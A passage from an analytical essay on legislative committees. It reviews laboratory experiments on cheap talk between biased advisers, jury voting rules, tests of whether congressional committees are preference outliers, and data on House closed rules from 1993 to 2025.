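| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
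| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 |

However many advisers the principal adds, their worth never exceeds 1/r. Nor does averaging remove a bias that they all share.

Shared errors also limit how accurate a vote can be. Suppose that half the time all members of a panel rely on the same source, which is right 70 per cent of the time, and that otherwise they have independent evidence that is equally accurate. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.5. A majority of eleven members is right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent if their evidence were always independent, and no panel under majority rule, however large, can exceed 85 per cent.

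Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension between the independence and the competence that most such theorems require. Advisers often become more accurate by reading the same good sources, but this also makes their remaining errors more alike. A principal may therefore do better with fewer advisers who use different data. At equal accuracy, two advisers with independent errors are more useful than a hundred whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

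## Laboratory experiments on committee rules and expert panels

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows θ and so can measure how far each adviser exaggerates. The experimenter can also change one rule while keeping the rest of the game the same.

Battaglini and colleagues used this method to test the models of committees with opposed members. They believe theirs was the first experiment to compare open and closed rules. In the main part, 320 undergraduates in Hong Kong each played 30 rounds in a fixed role. In each round, the computer drew a state between 0 and 100 and showed it to two advisers but not to the decision maker, who represented the floor. One adviser's ideal point was above the state and the other's was below it, by 10 points in some sessions and 20 in others.

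Under the open rule, each adviser reported a number and the decision maker could choose any policy from 0 to 100. Under the closed rule, one adviser's number served as a bill and the other's only as a speech, and the decision maker had to choose between the bill and a status quo of 50. In a third version, a single adviser reported under the open rule. Players earned more the closer the policy was to their own ideal points. After each round, they saw the true state and were randomly assigned to new groups.

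The table converts the results to the 0-to-1 scale of the models. With no information, the floor would lose 0.083.

| Rule and number of advisers | Bias b | Floor's loss in the experiment | Gilligan and Krehbiel's prediction | Krishna and Morgan's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, two | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Closed, two | 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Open, one | 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
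| Open, two | 0.2 | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0 |
| Closed, two | 0.2 | 0.037 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| Open, one | 0.2 | 0.038 | 0.061 | 0.061 |

### What happened under each rule

More biased advisers were less useful, as Gilligan and Krehbiel predicted. With two advisers under the open rule, a one-point rise in the state raised the policy by 0.85 points when the bias was 10, but by only 0.60 points when it was 20. In Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium, the policy would have followed the state exactly at both levels of bias. That equilibrium requires the decision maker to respond to conflicting reports in a way that makes lying unprofitable, but the students did so in only about half of the states.

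Krishna and Morgan's account of the closed rule was no more accurate. It predicts that the proposer will offer the floor's ideal point in most states, but proposers did so about 3 per cent of the time. They offered their own ideal point 70 per cent of the time at the lower bias and 53 per cent at the higher one. Decision makers seem to have understood this. They passed nearly every bill below 50, because a proposer who always wants a higher policy than they do will propose a cut only when the state is low. They rejected more than half of the bills slightly above 50.

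The closed rule moved policy towards the author's ideal point, producing a distributional loss of about 0.004, compared with less than 0.001 under the open rule. Gilligan and Krehbiel expected the closed rule to yield better information in return, but the informational loss was about the same under both rules. At the lower bias it was 0.0087 under the closed rule and 0.0093 under the open rule, and at the higher bias it was 0.033 and 0.030.

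On balance the floor did better under the open rule at both levels of bias. The evidence is thin, because each test compares four session averages with four others. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one at the lower bias about 6 per cent of the time, and a gap as large as the one at the higher bias about 17 per cent of the time.

Battaglini and colleagues conclude that their findings support Gilligan and Krehbiel. That is fair about how people behaved, but less so about which rule a chamber should choose. Gilligan and Krehbiel's model favours the closed rule when b is 0.2, which the experiment does not support. The results leaned towards the open rule at both levels of b, as Krishna and Morgan recommended, although the players did not behave as their model requires.

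The result for the closed rule also depends on whether the member who makes the speech can name a range for the state instead of a single number, as Gilligan and Krehbiel's original model allows. When the experimenters allowed this, the informational loss under the closed rule at the lower bias fell to 0.0047, about half the loss under the open rule. The floor's total loss was then slightly lower under the closed rule than under the open rule, but the difference was not significant. At the higher bias, the change had little effect on the informational loss. The comparison is not quite even, because players under the open rule could still send only single numbers.

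### Is a second adviser worth having?

Both theories predict that two opposed advisers will inform the floor much better than one, but the experiment found no significant difference. Battaglini and colleagues attribute this to a "confusion effect". Decision makers tended to follow a single report, but when they received two conflicting reports they sometimes ignored both and chose 50, the best policy for someone who knows nothing about the state. Choices within half a point of 50 made up 4 per cent of the total at the lower bias and 11 per cent at the higher one, although the state was that close to 50 in no more than about 1 per cent of rounds.

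This effect probably explains less than it seems to. In more than 95 per cent of rounds, one adviser reported a number above the truth and the other a number below it, with an average gap of 48 points at the lower bias and 75 at the higher one. If decision makers had ignored most conflicting reports, policy could not have followed the state as closely as it did. Most chose something near the midpoint of the two reports. Even a choice of 50 could be sensible, because advisers often reported 0 and 100, and that pair gives little information about the state.

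A second adviser may have helped more than the significance tests suggest. The floor's loss was 30 per cent lower with two advisers than with one at the lower bias, and 20 per cent lower at the higher bias. In extra sessions that kept the same players together for all the rounds, the reductions were 59 per cent (significant) and 43 per cent (not significant). At the lower bias, the floor lost less than 0.002 in three of the six fixed groups, which is close to full revelation. Six groups is a very small sample, but these sessions resemble a legislature more than the main ones do, because a committee and its chamber also deal with each other repeatedly.

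Other experiments on a single issue also suggest that a second adviser helps little. In *The limited value of a second opinion* (Minozzi and Woon 2019), the advisers spoke one after the other. Decision makers did no better with two advisers than with one, whether the advisers leaned the same way or in opposite directions. They extracted about the same amount of information in every version, and more than theory predicts.

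In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024) had 192 students in Italy play a game in which the decision maker had to guess whether a hidden number was positive or negative. One adviser always wanted the answer "positive" and the other "negative", and each paid a penalty in proportion to the size of any lie. Decision makers guessed wrong 27.8 per cent of the time with one adviser and 26.0 per cent with two. Adding the second adviser roughly doubled the total penalties for lying, which left the players as a group worse off.

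When the two reports agreed on the sign, decision makers almost always followed them. When each adviser reported the sign that suited them, decision makers chose "negative" 51 per cent of the time. Albertazzi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that decision makers disregarded the reports, but decision makers who weighed both reports carefully would also have chosen "negative" about half the time, because the two answers are symmetric in the game. The error rate is better evidence that the second report added little.

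Competition can even do harm. *Trust me* (2022) describes an experiment in which sellers told buyers about the quality of their own products. Sellers with poor products tended to lie more when they had a competitor, and both buyers and sellers earned less. By contrast, Albertazzi and colleagues cite an experiment by Sheth (2021) in which advisers could stay silent but could not lie, and competition led to more disclosure and better outcomes for the people receiving the information.

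### Giving each adviser a separate issue

Battaglini's theory of policies with two parts has done better in the laboratory, provided the division of labour is obvious. In *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) gave 492 students in Taiwan a simplified version with two issues and two possible answers to each. Guessing would give the right answer on both issues 25 per cent of the time. Decision makers got both issues right 39 per cent of the time with one adviser and 48 per cent with two. In a version where each adviser always agreed with the decision maker about one of the issues, the figures were 45 and 73 per cent.

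Success rose most, from 48 to 84 per cent, when each adviser could report only on the issue where their interests matched the decision maker's. In theory this limit should have made no difference, because the decision maker could have ignored the rest of each report. But it removed the contradictions that the decision maker would otherwise have had to interpret.

The gain largely disappeared when Lai and colleagues ruled out one of the four combinations of answers. The two advisers' reports could then point to the impossible combination, as in Ambrus and Takahashi's example of a budget that exceeds 100 per cent. The rate at which players reported truthfully and the decision maker acted correctly fell from 84 to 50 per cent.

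Vespa and Wilson, in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, tested a harder version on 249 students in New York, with 129,600 possible states. They scored decisions from 0 per cent, for a policy no closer to the truth than an uninformed choice, to 100 per cent, for a perfect one. When each adviser was biased on only one issue, the average score was 77 per cent, and decision makers found the exact state in 58 of 240 late rounds. When both advisers were biased on both issues, the decision maker could in theory still learn the exact state, but the average score fell to 56 per cent if the biases were unequal on each issue and 39 per cent if they were equal.

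The advisers were only partly responsible, because decision makers treated the two issues as separate problems and missed what one revealed about the other. Suppose two advisers both want higher farm payments than the floor does, but one wants more land left unplanted and the other wants less. If both exaggerate in proportion to their biases, a careful decision maker would use the gap between their land figures to work out how much they had inflated their payment figures, and correct for it. Vespa and Wilson found no sign that anyone did this.

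These results support Battaglini's suggestion that a legislature should divide subjects among committees so that each handles the part on which its preferences match the legislature's. They also suggest that the division has to be explicit, because a chamber will probably learn much less if every committee testifies on everything and members have to work out which one to believe on each subject.

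### More truth than theory predicts

The lone adviser in Hong Kong was far more useful than theory predicts. With b = 0.1, the floor should have lost at least 0.031 but lost only 0.013. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, describe this as one of two regular findings from 25 years of experiments, the other being that advisers convey less information as their preferences move away from the listener's. Advisers in these games add something to the true number, usually less than would serve them best, instead of sending the vague "low" and "high" messages of Crawford and Sobel's model. Listeners can work out roughly how much to subtract.

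The excess honesty might have been a side effect of making people report numbers, since it is hard to be vague with a number. Minozzi and Woon therefore let some of their 74 students write whatever they liked. The biases were equivalent to b = 0.2 and b = 0.4, and theory predicts no communication at b = 0.4. The correlation between the policy and the state was 0.47 with numbers and 0.64 with free text, so ordinary language made the excess honesty stronger. Most of the extra earnings went to the advisers.

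Lafky, Lai and Lim distinguish two main kinds of explanation, those based on preferences, such as a dislike of lying, and those based on limited strategic thinking. The difference matters for legislatures because practice should improve people's strategy but may not reduce their dislike of lying. Some evidence suggests that practice has an effect. When Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two advisers with private biases report at the same time, exaggeration grew over the rounds and communication deteriorated, although Albertazzi and colleagues describe the overall outcome as close to full revelation. In an earlier experiment, *Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment* (Minozzi and Woon 2012), political wording in the instructions affected how people played at first but not by the end.

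People sometimes reveal less than theory predicts. In the Italian experiment, the penalties for lying made full revelation possible in theory, yet only about half of the reports were true. The amount people reveal seems to vary less across rules than the models predict, because people are more honest than expected where the models predict vagueness and less honest where the models allow full revelation.

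The case for delegation is weaker when advisers are more honest than theory predicts. A principal who hands over full authority loses b², which is 0.010 at b = 0.1 and 0.040 at b = 0.2. In the Hong Kong experiment, decision makers who listened to one adviser lost 0.013 and 0.038 at these values of b, so full delegation would have had almost no advantage. Delegation with the best cap would still have reduced the losses to 0.009 and 0.029 if the agent had behaved as the theory assumes.

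Lai and Lim (2012), in *Authority and Communication in the Laboratory*, let principals either delegate a decision or keep it and listen to an agent. Principals delegated more often than not when delegation was the better choice in theory, but a fair number kept their authority, and their agents told them more than theory predicts. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, found that many people kept control even when giving it up would have earned them more.

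### Experiments on juries

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested Feddersen and Pesendorfer's claim that unanimity leads jurors to vote against their own evidence. Panels had three or six members, each with evidence that was right 70 per cent of the time. The table shows how often members voted to convict under unanimity, without discussion, when their own evidence favoured acquittal. The last two columns give the rate of wrongful convictions that this behaviour implies, assuming that members whose evidence favoured conviction always voted for it.

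| Panel size | Votes against own evidence, theory | Votes against own evidence, experiment | Implied wrongful convictions, theory | Implied wrongful convictions, experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 36% | 14% | 17% |
| 6 | 65% | 48% | 19% | 7% |

People clearly voted strategically, but the harm that Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted did not follow. Members of the larger panels were more willing to vote against their own evidence, though not by enough to make wrongful convictions rise with the size of the panel. Unanimity in fact produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule, but it led to too many acquittals. At the rates in the table, a panel of six would acquit about 64 per cent of guilty defendants, compared with 49 per cent in theory.

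Some of the panels held a straw poll before the binding vote. Members mostly reported their own evidence in the poll and then tended to vote for the side the poll favoured. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, let groups of nine exchange messages freely. Without discussion, groups made clearly different decisions under simple majority, a larger majority and unanimity, much as theory predicts. Discussion made the differences much smaller and improved decisions under every rule.

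Gerardi and Yariv proved only that different voting rules can produce similar outcomes. Goeree and Yariv's groups came close to this result largely because members told each other what they knew, even when their interests conflicted. For a principal who appoints an advisory panel, allowing time for discussion may therefore matter more than setting the exact number of votes needed for a decision.

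### What student subjects and payments leave out

The Hong Kong advisers learned the state without having to do research, so the experiment could not test whether a closed rule leads a committee to take on that work. Even if the closed rule does badly in that experiment, it might still be worth having in a chamber whose committees would otherwise learn nothing. The decision maker also could not revoke the closed rule after seeing the bill, whereas a majority of the House can.

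Experimenters pay players according to a formula that gives them the preferences the model assumes, and they tell everyone what those preferences are. The results show how people play that game, but they cannot show that members of Congress have such preferences, that a committee's bias is a fixed distance known to the floor, or that a chamber of 435 people behaves like its median member.

The students' honesty is probably the hardest result to apply to a legislature. Players in Hong Kong earned an average of about $16 for 90 minutes, and most met new partners every round. Honesty could be rarer among lobbyists, who may have millions of dollars at stake and years of practice at exaggerating just enough. It could be more common among committee chairs, who may lose influence for years if colleagues catch them lying. A game among anonymous students can't show which of these pressures is stronger.

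## Voting records: are committees more extreme than the chamber?

Experimenters set each adviser's bias in the laboratory, but researchers studying real committees have to infer members' biases, usually from their floor votes. From the late 1980s, this became the main way to test the three accounts of why committees exist against each other, because the accounts predict different memberships, and both membership lists and votes are public.

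Under the distributive account, committees should consist of preference outliers, people whose wishes differ markedly from the chamber's. Most committees should resemble the chamber if the informational account is right. Evans explains that the chamber should then tolerate an outlying committee only if the committee's expertise is great enough to make up for its bias.

The partisan account compares a committee's members with their party. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins expected each party's members on a committee like Appropriations to resemble the whole party, because the committee's decisions affect every district. Agriculture's decisions matter greatly to a few districts and little to the rest, so the party has less reason to care if members from farm districts fill the seats.

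### The 1988 evidence

Barry Weingast and William Marshall made an influential case for the distributive account in 1988. They began with Kenneth Shepsle's figures on the committee requests of new House members between 1961 and 1974. About 59 per cent of these members got their first choice and 17 per cent got nothing they had asked for. Among members who put a given committee first, 94 per cent got it when it had more vacancies than requests, and 31 per cent when it had more than two requests for each vacancy. Weingast and Marshall saw a kind of auction, in which members bid for the seats they value most by giving up their chances elsewhere. Cox and McCubbins pointed out that more than 40 per cent of new members' requests failed, which is hard to reconcile with members choosing their own committees.

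Weingast and Marshall then used interest-group ratings from 1978 to compare committee members with the rest of the House. Each group picks votes it cares about and scores members from 0 to 100 by how often they took its side. The test statistic, t, is the gap between the committee's average score and the rest of the House's, divided by the size of gap that chance typically produces. Researchers usually treat a t above about 2 as significant.

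| Committee or subcommittee | Rating used | Members | Average on committee | Average in rest of House | Reported t | Recalculated t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Services | National Security Index | 38 | 76.8 | 59.1 | 17.9 | 3.7 |
| International Relations | National Security Index | 37 | 50.2 | 61.7 | 11.4 | 2.3 |
| International Economic Policy and Trade | National Security Index | 7 | 51.3 | 60.8 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
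| Consumer Protection and Finance | Americans for Democratic Action | 8 | 55.5 | 37.9 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| Economic Opportunity | AFL-CIO (trade unions) | 4 | 60.0 | 50.4 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Two environmental subcommittees | League of Conservation Voters | 28 | 58.3 | 46.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Every reported gap was significant, and most were highly significant. But when Tim Groseclose re-examined the figures in 1994, he could not reproduce them. He concluded that the strong results came from incorrectly performed tests, and that nobody had shown that committees generally tend to be outliers.

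The published numbers look suspicious. A gap of 17.7 points on Armed Services gives a t of 17.9 only if the standard error is about one point. For a committee of 38, that would require members' ratings to have a standard deviation of about 6 points on a 100-point scale. The bottom row of the table implies a standard deviation of about 28, which is far more plausible for a House with two parties. The last column applies that figure to every row as a rough check, which is not Groseclose's own correction. By this rough check, Armed Services was clearly more hawkish than the House, International Relations was probably less so, and the environmental subcommittees were probably greener. The results for the three small subcommittees might be due to chance.

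Weingast and Marshall also cited evidence that does not depend on ratings. John Ferejohn had found that each member a state had on the Public Works Committee brought it an extra 0.63 new projects. Douglas Arnold had found that applications for water and sewage grants succeeded 31 per cent of the time when the local member sat on the relevant appropriations subcommittee, and 18 per cent of the time when the member sat on neither of the committees involved. Members of these committees evidently did well for their districts, but they could do so without having unusual views about national policy.

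### Krehbiel finds few outliers

In *Are Congressional Committees Composed of Preference Outliers?*, Krehbiel (1990) ran conventional tests on interest-group ratings from the 96th to 99th Congresses (1979 to 1986) to see whether committees were more extreme than the legislature and whether their members were more alike. With few exceptions, he could not reject the hypothesis that a committee and its chamber had the same preferences.

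Krehbiel's book the following year used ratings by 14 groups. Most House committees in 1985–86 did not differ significantly from the House on two general measures of liberalism and conservatism. For nine committees, he also had ratings from groups concerned with the committee's own subject. Armed Services was again clearly more favourable to defence spending than the House. Education and Labor and a few others also differed from the House, but mostly not by a statistically significant amount.

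Most committees therefore passed as representative. Whether they really were depends on three disputes about method.

### What the tests can miss

One dispute concerns committee size. Suppose House members' ratings have a standard deviation of 30, and farm-minded members have an advantage in getting seats on a committee of 40. On average, this advantage raises the committee's mean rating 7 points above that of the other members. Chance typically produces a gap of about 5 points in either direction, so a significance test requires a gap of about 10 points to reject "no difference". The test would detect a 7-point tilt only 29 per cent of the time, and would miss even a 14-point tilt one time in five. A researcher who tested a dozen mildly biased committees would therefore expect to find no significant bias in most of them.

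The tests also check only whether random assignment could have produced the gap. In the informational models, the size of the gap matters even if it arose by luck. If rating points translated directly into the models' scale, a committee 9 points above the floor would have a bias of 0.09, and the floor would lose 0.029 under an open rule instead of nothing. No one knows how rating points actually translate, which is another reason not to read "insignificant" as "small".

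A second dispute is over whether to compare means or medians. Suppose the House's mean and median ratings are both 50, and the seven members of a subcommittee have ratings of 10, 10, 20, 70, 75, 80 and 85. Their mean is also 50, so a test of means finds no difference. But their median is 70, and the median member decides what the subcommittee reports. Grofman, Koetzle and colleagues note that the mean and median of such scores can differ widely in Congress, because members cluster by party, with few in between. The informational models represent the floor by its median, so medians are the better comparison, but Krehbiel's critics and defenders often had to argue over means.

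In the third and most damaging dispute, Hall and Grofman (1990) argue in *The Committee Assignment Process and the Conditional Nature of Committee Bias* that floor votes are the wrong evidence for any version of the outlier claim, even votes on the committee's own subject. Forty members from farm districts, half of them liberal and half conservative, could match the House exactly on a general ideology score and still all want higher farm payments than the House does. A farm group's rating ought to reveal this, but it is also based on floor votes.

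Their reason comes from the distributive account. Suppose ten farm bills reach the floor. The committee's members vote for all ten because they want the aid. The other members would support only four on their own preferences, but they vote for nine to keep their side of a trade. A farm group would rate the committee at 100 and everyone else at 90. The more reliably members honour the trade, the more alike the two groups look, so the distributive account also predicts a finding of no difference.

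Hall and Grofman looked at constituencies instead. Using data on farming in each state, they found that senators on the agriculture panels tended to be more pro-farmer than the Senate as a whole. They concluded that biased committees are "not so much rare" as conditional, appearing in some policy areas but not others.

Constituencies are also an ambiguous measure, because a senator from a farm state probably wants more farm aid than most senators and probably also finds farm policy easier to learn. In the models, this senator has a larger bias b and a smaller cost of specialization k. In Krehbiel's theory, a chamber may accept the larger bias to get the smaller cost, so a committee full of farm-state senators could fit either the distributive or the informational account.

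### Comparing real committees with random ones

Groseclose tried to avoid the problems with averages. *Re-Testing Committee Composition Hypotheses for the U.S. Congress* (Espino and Franz, 2003) describes his method. For each of ten real committees in 1985, he had a computer draw 20,000 random committees of the same size from the House, so each random version of the Agriculture Committee had 43 members. He then counted how many random committees had a median rating at least as far from the House's median as the real committee's. If fewer than 5 per cent did, he considered the real committee an outlier. The test does not assume any particular shape for the distribution of ratings.

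Espino and Franz repeated the work and found that the random draws sometimes gave the minority party most of the seats, which never happens on a real committee. This occurred in 12 per cent of draws for that House and 39 per cent for the more evenly divided House of 1997. They therefore ran the test again with each committee's party ratio fixed to match the House's. The table gives six of their 21 comparisons for 1985.

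| Committee | Rating by | Random committees at least as extreme | The same, with party ratio fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Services | American Security Council | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Appropriations | Chamber of Commerce | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Foreign Affairs | American Security Council | 6.8% | 3.6% |
| Education and Labor | AFL-CIO | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Agriculture | National Farmers Union | 28.6% | 32.2% |
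| Interior | League of Conservation Voters | 53.8% | 69.8% |

Without fixing the party ratio, only Armed Services and Appropriations are significant at the 5 per cent level, and about one of the 21 comparisons would be by chance. Groseclose concluded that it is difficult to reject the idea that members are assigned to committees at random. Espino and Franz agree, and say that fixing the party ratio makes no significant difference. That seems too cautious, because fixing it raises the number of significant committees from two to four. Two of the four, Armed Services and Foreign Affairs, are the full committees that also stood out in 1978.

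Groseclose also tested the opposite prediction, that committees are closer to the floor than randomly chosen ones would be. Espino and Franz found one such case among the 21, about what chance would produce, and it disappeared when they held the party ratio fixed. This is weaker evidence against the informational account than it seems, because a randomly chosen committee is already representative on average, and a chamber might be satisfied with that.

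The Interior Committee's overall rating on environmental votes looked ordinary. But only 0.3 per cent of random groups of House Democrats were as green as the committee's Democrats, and only 2 per cent of random groups of House Republicans were as far in the opposite direction as its Republicans. The committee was therefore heterogeneous in the models' sense, though a test of medians would classify it as representative. This evidence is suggestive at best, since four of the 42 tests on party groups were significant at the 5 per cent level and chance would produce about two.

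By 1997 the Republicans had a majority and the committee was called Resources. Espino and Franz found that the committee as a whole was an outlier on environmental votes that year, the only outlier in eight comparisons. They had no defence ratings for 1997, so they could not check whether Armed Services still stood out.

### Why the studies disagree

Evans counts dozens of published articles that touch on the question, including Snyder and Londregan's *Comparing Committee and Floor Preferences* (1995). According to Evans, researchers who use broad ideology scores find few outliers, those who use ratings from specialized groups find more, and those who use the characteristics of members' districts find the most. Scott Adler and John Lapinski, for example, used economic, social and geographic data on districts over several decades from 1943 and found ample evidence of unrepresentative committees.

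*The Effects of Measurement and Methods Decisions on Committee Preference Outlier Results* (2008) tested this explanation. It applied several statistical methods to the same subject-specific ratings, over a longer period than earlier studies. It then compared the results with earlier ones that used the same method but a different measure of preferences. The choice of measure explained most of the contradictions. Subject-specific ratings showed outlying tendencies on every committee where a conditional version of the distributive account predicts them.

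State legislatures fit this pattern less well. *Outlying committees in the statehouse* (2000) examines the lower houses of 12 states using roll calls, member surveys and constituency characteristics. Outlying committees were rare, especially among the important committees that control a chamber's business. If the choice of measure explained everything, the constituency data should have shown more outlying committees. Small committee sizes may partly explain why so few were found. In a house of 100 members with the same spread of ratings as before, a committee of 15 would have to differ from the rest by about 16 points for a test of means to detect the difference.

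### How members get their seats

Recent work has shifted from what committees prefer to how members join them. In *The Partisanship of House Committees and Member Self-Selection*, Ryan (2021) used roll calls taken inside House committees between 1995 and 2017. The shares of Democrats and Republicans who voted yes differed by an average of 54 percentage points per vote on Agriculture and 94 on Rules.

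Members from districts that leaned heavily towards one party tended to take seats on the more partisan committees, and members from evenly divided districts on the less partisan ones. Members were more likely to leave a committee that did not match their district. Ryan suggests that a seat on a partisan committee helps members show their positions to voters. Committees that can direct money to a district also remained attractive for that reason, so Ryan's explanation adds a motive to the distributive account without replacing the existing one.

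In Ryan's data, members of the least partisan committees divided less by party in committee than they did on the floor, while members of the most partisan committees divided more. How extreme a member looks therefore depends on which questions come to a vote, which is a weakness of using floor votes to measure preferences. Ryan's measure has a related weakness, because committees settle many uncontroversial matters without a recorded vote.

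The two parties in the Senate assign committee seats differently. Thakur (2025), in *A matching theory perspective on legislative organization*, finds that Republicans in effect choose seats in order of seniority, though sitting members can keep the seats they have. When a Republican senator asked party leader Bob Dole for help with an assignment, Dole replied that seniority decided them all. Democrats first try to give each senator their first choice, and a party panel votes when too many want the same committee.

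Under the Democratic system, a senator who truthfully asks for the most popular committee may not get it and then find the second choice already taken, so asking for a less popular committee can be the better strategy. Thakur found that new Democratic senators listed the most prestigious committees first somewhat less often than longer-serving ones did, although the gap could be due to chance. This incentive makes requests a poor guide to what members want, which weakens the kind of inference that Weingast and Marshall drew from House requests.

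The informational account also has a difficulty here, because in its models the chamber chooses how biased a committee will be. In the Senate, each party fills its own seats, and the floor customarily approves the lists without debate. A majority could reject a list that produced a badly biased committee, but nobody appears to adjust each committee's preferences to suit the floor.

### What membership can settle

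The House Armed Services Committee of the late 1970s and 1980s was an outlier on defence in every test that used a defence rating. Foreign Affairs was probably an outlier in the other direction in 1978. The evidence on the agriculture committees depends on the measure. The House committee looked ordinary when measured by its members' votes on farm bills, but the Senate panels looked biased when measured by how much farming their members' states did. On general ideology, most committees were too close to the chamber for the tests to detect a difference.

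This evidence is enough to reject the strongest distributive claim, that committees in general consist of outliers. It is much weaker support for the informational account, because partisan theories also predict that most committees will be representative. *Outlying committees in the statehouse* treats its results as support for both the partisan and informational accounts. Espino and Franz add that when the two parties' members are already far apart, leaders could pick committee members at random and still get the partisans they want.

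Biased committees are not decisive evidence against the informational account either. Krehbiel allows for them when their members can acquire expertise easily, and in Ambrus and colleagues' model a chamber picks a biased committee to get information from a biased lobbyist. Because the theory can accommodate both representative and biased committees, membership alone is not a sharp enough test of it. The accounts differ more clearly over whether a chamber should protect a biased committee's bills from amendment.

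## House records: which committee bills are closed to amendment

If the House uses closed rules to reward expertise, the committees that get them should know their subjects well and want roughly what the floor wants. Committees whose members disagree with one another may also get closed rules, at least in Gilligan and Krehbiel's model. The partisan account predicts closed rules for any bill the majority party's leaders want to pass unchanged.

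In 1994 the political scientist Barbara Sinclair argued that leaders were using special rules to pass the party's programme. Douglas Dion and John Huber formalized this partisan argument in 1996 with a model in which the Rules Committee uses restrictive rules to obtain policies away from the median member's ideal point. The mechanism does not depend on expertise. For example, members who want $5 billion in farm aid will pass an $8 billion bill under a closed rule if the only alternative is no aid.

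The example works only if the floor cannot rewrite the rule, but the floor formally has that power. Before voting on a special rule, the House votes on the "previous question", a motion to end debate. If the motion fails, a member who opposed it, usually from the minority party, takes control of the debate and may offer an amendment to the rule. But as the Congressional Research Service's *Offering an Amendment on the House Floor Under a Structured Rule* (2026) explains, the motion rarely fails because majority members usually vote for it.

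On June 30, 2026, the House ended debate on a special rule by 215–210 and then rejected the rule by 198–224, according to the bill tracker Legilist (2026). At least 17 members therefore voted to end debate but not for the rule. They could have helped the minority rewrite it, but they let it fail. The defeat held up the annual defence bill, and Speaker Mike Johnson sent the House home early, according to Roll Call's *Recess to start early in House after GOP frustration boils over* (2026). Members who will not work with the other party to change a rule can only choose between the leaders' terms and no bill, as in the farm example.

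Krehbiel disputed Dion and Huber's argument in a 1997 reply, and later evidence gives his side some support. Ambrus, Sándor and You found in 2012 that closed rules were less likely for bills from more biased sponsors. Gilligan and Krehbiel's model predicts this. The finding is harder to explain with the partisan model, in which bills far from the median most need protection from amendment. But a sponsor's bias only roughly indicates a committee's, and leaders strongly influence which bills reach the floor.

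### Bills that no committee reported

A more basic check is whether the bills with closed rules had been "reported" by a committee, meaning that the committee had voted to send them to the floor. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Special Rules Providing for the Original Consideration of Legislation in the House* (2019) counts the unreported bills considered under special rules and how many of those had closed rules. Subtracting these counts from the totals gives the comparison below.

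| Years | Closed rules on reported bills | Closed rules on unreported bills |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | 12 of 91 (13%) | 28 of 34 (82%) |
| 2007–08 | 27 of 128 (21%) | 32 of 35 (91%) |
| 2009–10 | 17 of 76 (22%) | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| 2011–12 | 19 of 101 (19%) | 31 of 38 (82%) |
| 2013–14 | 25 of 95 (26%) | 47 of 54 (87%) |
| All ten years | 100 of 491 (20%) | 159 of 190 (84%) |

Bills that had been through a committee were about a quarter as likely to get a closed rule as bills that had not. If closed rules mainly rewarded committee work, the bills that had been through a committee should have been more likely to get one.

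The figures for 2013–14 need care because 19 of the 47 unreported measures considered under closed rules came to the floor in a single week, during the government shutdown of October 2013. Leaders brought up small measures that week, most of them to reopen a single programme, such as the national parks or Head Start. Without those 19, closed rules still covered 28 of the other 35 unreported measures, or 80 per cent.

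The House considered the 2013 farm bill under both kinds of procedure. The Agriculture Committee reported a bill, the special rule allowed 103 amendments, and the House voted the bill down. Leaders then took out the food stamp programme and brought back the farm provisions as a new bill, which no committee had reported, and the House passed it under a closed rule. The closed rule protected a deal among Republicans, but the Agriculture Committee had written most of the text, so an unreported bill can still be largely a committee's work.

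### Which committees' bills stay open

The pattern among reported bills fits the informational account better. The Bipartisan Policy Center's list of every special rule from 2013–14 includes 25 closed rules on reported bills. At least seven of these covered tax bills, on subjects such as the research credit and the child tax credit. The House evidently kept, in part, its old practice of closing tax bills to amendment, which Gilligan and Krehbiel saw as a reward for good work.

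Eleven of the 12 open or modified open rules in those two years were for appropriations bills. (A modified open rule limits the time for amendments or requires members to publish them in advance.) The House also permitted 172 listed amendments to the 2013 defence authorization bill. Gilligan and Krehbiel's model can account for this openness, even though Fenno's subjects praised the Appropriations Committee's expertise. In the model, a floor should often keep its power to amend a biased committee's bills, and Appropriations and Armed Services were the two clearest outliers in the 1985 voting data.

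This compares two years of lists with voting data almost 30 years older, so it shows only that the theory could fit. There are other possible explanations. Tax bills may be closed because changing one part can upset the revenue total, and spending bills may be open because they come up every year and contain something for nearly every member to amend. Several of the other closed rules on reported bills were for bills on abortion, the 2010 health law and the labour relations board, where the parties disagreed about aims more than facts.

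### From 9 per cent to 84 per cent

The table shows how the House's use of closed rules has grown. It counts each measure separately, since one special rule often covers several. The middle column includes structured rules, which allow only the amendments the Rules Committee has picked, and similar rules that allow just one amendment.

| Years | Open or modified open | Selected amendments only | Closed |
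|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–94 | 44% | 47% | 9% |
| 1995–96 | 58% | 28% | 14% |
| 2001–02 | 37% | 41% | 22% |
| 2009–10 | 0% | 66% | 34% |
| 2013–14 | 8% | 44% | 48% |
| 2017–18 | 0% | 45% | 55% |
| 2023–24 | under 1% | 42% | 58% |
| 2025 | 0% | 16% | 84% |

The figures up to 2014 come from the Bipartisan Policy Center, and the closed share for 2017–18 comes from LegBranch's *Special House rules explained*. The House Rules Committee's *Survey of Activities of the House Committee on Rules* (2025) is the official source for the 118th Congress (2023–24). It lists 200 rules, of which 115 were closed, one was modified open and none were fully open. Don Wolfensberger, who compiled the Bipartisan Policy Center's tables, had counted 56 per cent as closed up to May 22, 2024.

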